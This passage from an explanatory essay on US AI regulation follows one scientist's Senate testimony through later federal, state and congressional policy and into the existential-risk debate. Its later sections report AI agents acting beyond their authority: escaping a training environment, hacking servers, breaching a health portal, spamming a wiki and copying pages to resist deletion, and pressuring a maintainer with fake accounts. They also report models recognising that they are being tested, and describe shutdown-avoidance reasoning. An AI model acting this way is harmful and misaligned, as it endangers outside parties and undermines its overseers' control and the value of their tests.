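President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. That April, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, which still kept some of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
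|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Tests before use, monitoring afterwards, and a review by officials who did not build the system | Kept |
| Clear responsibility | A chief AI officer in each agency | Kept |
| Stated harms and mitigation | An impact assessment, and a separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination | Assessment kept, separate duty dropped |
| Notice and explanation | Notice to people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Dropped |
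| Human alternatives and recourse | Human review of such decisions, and an opt-out where practicable | Review kept where appropriate, opt-out dropped |
| Mandatory reporting | A yearly public inventory of AI uses | Kept |

Agencies had until April 2026 to comply with the new version. A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, bars vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. This is close to what Venkatasubramanian had told Peters about data.

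The loss of notice is probably the most serious change. People can still appeal, but they may face the same problem as the client in the Blueprint's Medicaid case.

The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website in January 2025, when the new administration replaced the whole site, as new administrations usually do. The National Archives keeps a copy. The document was never binding, so its removal did not take away anyone's legal rights.

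### Colorado's law on automated decisions

States moved faster than Congress. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,000 state AI bills by mid-2025, many of them about algorithmic bias.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to what Venkatasubramanian had wanted. It required private companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies that used AI for these decisions would have had to assess its impact, notify people and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. The same ideas were already in the Blueprint and in European proposals, so the resemblance does not show that he influenced the law.

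The act never took effect. Legislators first moved its starting date from February to June 2026. Then Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notice on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

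PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) interprets the change more favorably, as a shift in the state's attention from the technology to its results. This is roughly what Thierer recommended. But without testing, the state may learn of bad results only after people have suffered them, and the tax and health-care cases suggest that researchers could take years to find a pattern that no individual can see.

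The new law starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Business and consumer groups are still fighting over the details. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked Colorado for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw also complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost. Nobody asked Venkatasubramanian about cost in 2023, and it remains one of the larger gaps in the case for his safeguards.

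### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules of this kind. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either the courts or Congress.

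In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the draft's most disputed feature, a three-year block on certain state AI laws. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models during that period but left states free to regulate deployment.

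In return, the makers of the most advanced models would have had to hire licensed outside auditors. Venkatasubramanian had also asked for independent scrutiny, but of a different set of systems. The audits would have looked for catastrophic risks in a few very capable models, so they would have missed a simple program that wrongly cuts someone's benefits. The override could also have affected his safeguards. Most of them apply when an organisation uses a system on people, and states could still have regulated that use. But a state would have had a weaker legal case for requiring developers to test for bias before selling a product.

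On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the June draft. The bill focuses on the largest developers and requires independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve state rules for organisations that deploy AI. In November Trahan proposed going further and letting any more protective state law stand, Broadband Breakfast reported.

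None of this had become law by the end of November, and Democrats take over the House in January 2027. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but did not expect them to act quickly. Even if the FRONTIER Act passes, private companies would still have no general federal duty to tell people about automated decisions or offer them a human alternative.

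### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC, which Venkatasubramanian had picked to supervise companies, has acted, but hardly in the way he proposed. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

Even without a new statute, the FTC can use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against companies that sell or use AI. Thierer wanted regulators to try existing laws of this kind first. But that power mostly lets the FTC act after something has gone wrong. It does not require a company to test a hiring or tenant-screening program before using it on people.

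## His view of artificial general intelligence and existential risk

Peters ended the March 2023 hearing by asking the witnesses about AGI. He feared that Congress, too, would act on it only after the damage was done, and he mentioned the "apocalyptic, scary stories" people tell about it. Researchers discuss the serious version of these stories as existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

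### The last exchange of the hearing

Givens answered first and left the question of likelihood to the other two witnesses. She thought AGI would raise many of the same issues as existing systems, "simply supercharged", and that fast-changing systems would be even harder to govern. She said government agencies could not yet respond properly to the harm AI was doing in people's daily lives, and had to get that right before anyone could begin to think about the next generation of problems.

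Peters then explained that he had asked about likelihood because he was worried about speed. "AGI does not keep me up at night," Venkatasubramanian replied, according to the record of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine-learning system, and said it would be the same problem if "some fancy AGI" made the error. He described the new technology as "like the old tech, just supercharged," and bet that more powerful systems would do the same kinds of harm as existing ones and that rules written for the existing ones would adjust.

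Matheny spoke last and said "I do not know". He listed steps that would make sense whether AGI came soon or late: standards backed by outside tests or audits, control over where large amounts of computing power go, and more expertise among policymakers.

Givens and Venkatasubramanian sound similar, but Givens described present rules as a first step, while Venkatasubramanian described them as nearly all that was needed. Matheny also wanted outside testing, and added hardware controls in case testing was not enough. None of the three gave Peters a date or a probability.

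Venkatasubramanian was blunter in his written testimony, where he wrote that AI systems are not, "as some would have us believe", about to cause "the downfall of humanity". He left this clause out when he spoke. Taken literally, it denies only that the downfall is near. He also ended the document with a bleak future in which people are "at the mercy of technology" and those with money and power control the world. The danger in that future comes from people who use algorithms to get their way.

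### What his answer claimed

His answer to Peters combined a prediction about harm, a prediction about law and a judgement about priorities.

Venkatasubramanian predicted that stronger systems would injure people in the same ways as weaker ones. In his jail example, a defendant wrongly held before trial is no better off if the software is more advanced. But the example applies only if people use AGI for jobs they had already given to simpler programs. Matheny had warned the same senators about new pathogens and cyber weapons, which are not errors in decisions about individuals. Venkatasubramanian's prediction also covered cyber threats, though he had just passed Senator Rosen's question about how AI could help defend against them to Matheny, who he said had much more expertise.

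He had a better basis for saying that the rules would adapt, since the Blueprint regulates effects instead of methods. His reasoning holds as long as the new harms also come from decisions about people.

He told the senators that their time was "well spent" on the harms they could already see. Few people would disagree, but this is a reason to set AGI aside only if both of his predictions are right, because then addressing present harms would also take care of future ones with no extra effort. If either is wrong, Congress has to weigh a certain harm against an uncertain and much larger one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of a committee's time. But nobody can measure that probability or say how much a Senate hearing would lower it.

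### The case for a separate kind of danger

Four months later, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard the opposite view from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley with over 40 years in the field. He said his research concerned how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony*, called this the problem of control. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, whose work helped lay the foundations of modern machine learning, also testified at the hearing.

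This problem could arise even if the machine did not hate people. Suppose developers give a very capable system a goal that leaves out something people care about. If the system can plan, it can work out that it will fail to reach the goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal. It then has a reason to prevent this, whatever the goal is. The developers would notice and correct the mistake in a weak system, but they might not get the chance with one that can outmanoeuvre them.

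This differs from the cases Venkatasubramanian described. Michigan could repay the people its unemployment system had wronged, and researchers could find out why a health-care algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. All six of his safeguards assume that someone can still test, supervise or repair the system, so they can't adapt if people lose the ability to enforce them.

In response, an essay in Noema that supports his side argues that a superintelligent system would face many physical limits before it could "go rogue" in this way. Researchers would have several chances to reduce the danger by working on tangible problems, without making existential risk a global priority. If that is right, people will see smaller failures first and have time to learn from them. The argument is much weaker if AI capability grows faster than institutions react, which worried Peters.

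### Whether existential risk distracted Congress

Some people who worked on AI's present harms thought that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from those harms. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised an October 2023 Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Silicon Valley billionaires, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Blumenthal, who had questioned the witnesses in March. Critics feared that this network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

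Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded groups had formed in Washington within months. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that counts preventing an AI catastrophe among its top priorities, and some wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

The fellowships were legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which Matheny had recommended to Senator Rosen at the March hearing as one of the best ways to bring experts into government. The two accounts describe the same arrangement from different perspectives. A government without enough experts of its own will borrow them, and someone has to pay for them. Reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, as Venkatasubramanian suggested, would have reduced this dependence on borrowed experts, whether or not the fellows' advice was good.

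Access does not guarantee influence, though, and the record of the Senate's AI Insight Forums gives little sign that long-term risk dominated them. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) called the forum of 6 December the eighth and "penultimate" one. It was the one set aside for long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", and half of its two hours went to possible solutions. Janet Haven, who headed the research institute Data & Society, argued in her written statement for the forums that dealing with AI's future risks "begins with addressing the ways AI is harming Americans now".

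Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that when he tried to raise the "reckless race toward superintelligence" at the October forum, another attendee shut him down. Venkatasubramanian, who also attended, was pleasantly surprised that many of the business people there argued forcefully for regulation.

Later events make it harder to blame concern about existential risk for the lack of legislation. Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with both present harms and existential risk, since it also made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. According to Brookings, policymakers at the 2025 international AI summit in Paris had moved away from existential risk. The White House cut back the safeguards that year, when they should have gained ground if existential risk had been crowding out present harms. This evidence is imperfect because the new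 administration wanted less regulation of either kind, but it suggests that opposition to regulation did more to stop his safeguards than competition from people worried about extinction.

Several of those people also rejected the choice between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) accepted the danger of extinction but argued that it was no reason to stop talking about present harms. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio listed discrimination and the concentration of power among the harms he had discussed before, and wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry" about catastrophe. He told the publication Obsolete that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety was a false one.

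### Licensing the most advanced models

A more practical disagreement was over who should be allowed to build powerful systems. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". He also proposed safety standards and independent audits, and Emerson Collective's 2023 podcast *Technically Optimistic* recounts all three proposals. By October, according to TIME, Congress was considering a framework that would require companies to get a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models and make them legally responsible for the harm those models caused. A competing bill would have let companies certify their own systems as safe.

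Licensing tends to favour companies that can already get licences. OpenAI could pay for lawyers and safety tests more easily than a new competitor, so it was reasonable to be suspicious when OpenAI asked for a licensing rule. A high threshold reduces the problem because most small companies would never reach it, but it would still hinder the few that might challenge the leaders. The independent testing that Venkatasubramanian wanted would burden many more small firms.

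His comparison of AI with drugs, cars and planes also partly supports licensing, because US regulators approve new drugs and aircraft designs before anyone can sell them. In the podcast he complained that companies were doing "experimental evaluation on people in real time" instead of testing their systems first. But he wanted proof that a product worked for a particular use, whereas a licence for advanced models would depend on a system's capabilities, before anyone had chosen a use for it.

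Congress did not adopt licensing. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have required licences for auditors but not developers. It relied on transparency rules and a federal testing centre funded at $100 million a year. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, and reported that safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough.

### The agent incidents of 2026

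Venkatasubramanian held much the same position in July 2025. Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI's opportunities, threats* (2025) reported that he thought many fears about AI were overblown, including the fear that it would take over the planet. He compared AI to a calculator, another tool that expands what people can do. "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us," he said. He also said that the systems of the time gave "B-minus / C-plus answers" and were unlikely to replace people whose work needed creativity or experience. The freelance results of November 2026 have made that second remark outdated, though he was speaking only of systems that existed then.

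The comparison with a calculator is also outdated, because AI agents now act on their own. In the summer of 2026, agents broke out of an OpenAI training environment and hacked the servers of another technology company, Hugging Face, as the writer Robin Sloan recounts in *Mandatory viewing, summer 2026*. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported.

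In another episode, such behaviour continued on and off for weeks. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on a dormant German wiki for software developers on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the wiki on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits within a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, they began making backup copies. They stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down, and came back briefly in July.

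In a July test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. Pollak (2026), in *AI Intelligence Briefing*, summarises a Reuters report on what appears to be the same episode, in which a 24-year-old student in Texas spotted and stopped the attack.

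Many of these incidents support his prediction because they caused familiar harms, such as exposed health records, deception and hours of unpaid cleanup. In *Rogue AI*, Furze mentions a gym-goer in Australia who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's AI assistant, which is close to the everyday unfairness that the Blueprint describes. According to Fortune, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, but a false accusation produced by software is the sort of error Venkatasubramanian said he worried about.

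The causes are different, however. The health-care algorithm did what its designers had asked, but they had asked for the wrong thing. In the break-out at OpenAI, nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. The difference matters for law because a safeguard has to act on the cause of a harm, and a check for biased predictions would not have found the cause of the attack.

### Which safeguards would have applied

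Of his six safeguards, clear responsibility would probably have helped most easily. If a named person had been in charge of each group of agents, with the authority to stop them, the wiki's users might not have had to put up with them for a month. The wiki's moderator would also have benefited from having a person to turn to when a system fails.

Venkatasubramanian proposed mandatory reporting on the other five safeguards, including test results and plans for reducing risk, but he did not mention a deadline for telling outsiders that something had gone wrong. The incident reports in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to addressing the delay in telling Australia and the two months that Philadelphia's police waited to hear about the false tip.

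Independent testing is the most complicated of the three. It might have revealed that the agents were prone to this behaviour before they reached anyone's computers. But the UK institute is an independent tester, and its test did the damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the test ran with internet access enabled and the model's protections against cyber misuse disabled. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. A program that reads tissue scans cannot recognise a test, so a good score is more informative to a hospital than the same score would be to someone buying an agent.

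Another gap is that the safeguards are tied to deployment. Venkatasubramanian asked for guardrails on "the deployment of AI in society", with testing before deployment and clear oversight of deployments "that impact people". An agent that a company is still training has not been deployed, and its developers don't expect it to affect anyone outside the company. Under a strict reading, most of his list would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face in time to prevent the attack.

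Legislators could close this gap by applying the duties whenever a system is able to act on someone else's computers, whether or not its developer has released it. This would fit his approach because the rule would still be about effects on people. His claim that the rules would adjust is therefore partly right, but someone has to notice the gap and rewrite them, and Congress has not yet passed the original version.

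### What the incidents show about extinction

None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. People found the agents and, as far as the wiki's timeline shows, were able to stop them. Meanwhile, the harms that Venkatasubramanian wanted the committee to focus on have continued, as the long dispute over Idaho's benefits system shows.

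David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, drew a different conclusion even before the summer. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) argued from three earlier incidents that AI acting outside human control was no longer hypothetical. The later cases considerably strengthen that narrow point. They also show that consciousness is irrelevant, because an agent does not have to be alive to break into a health database. They are much weaker evidence that people would permanently lose control of a far more capable system, since a developer that can switch off its agent after a month still has some control, even if it is poor.

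Venkatasubramanian's phrase "It's us" still partly applies here. People decided to give these agents internet access and run them without adequate supervision, and the companies should answer for that. Russell could accept this and still ask what happens when the people responsible can no longer intervene.

Bengio has become more hopeful about that question. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026) that his new research had shifted his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". He is more optimistic because he thinks he has found a technical way to make powerful systems safe, not because he thinks they were never a special danger.
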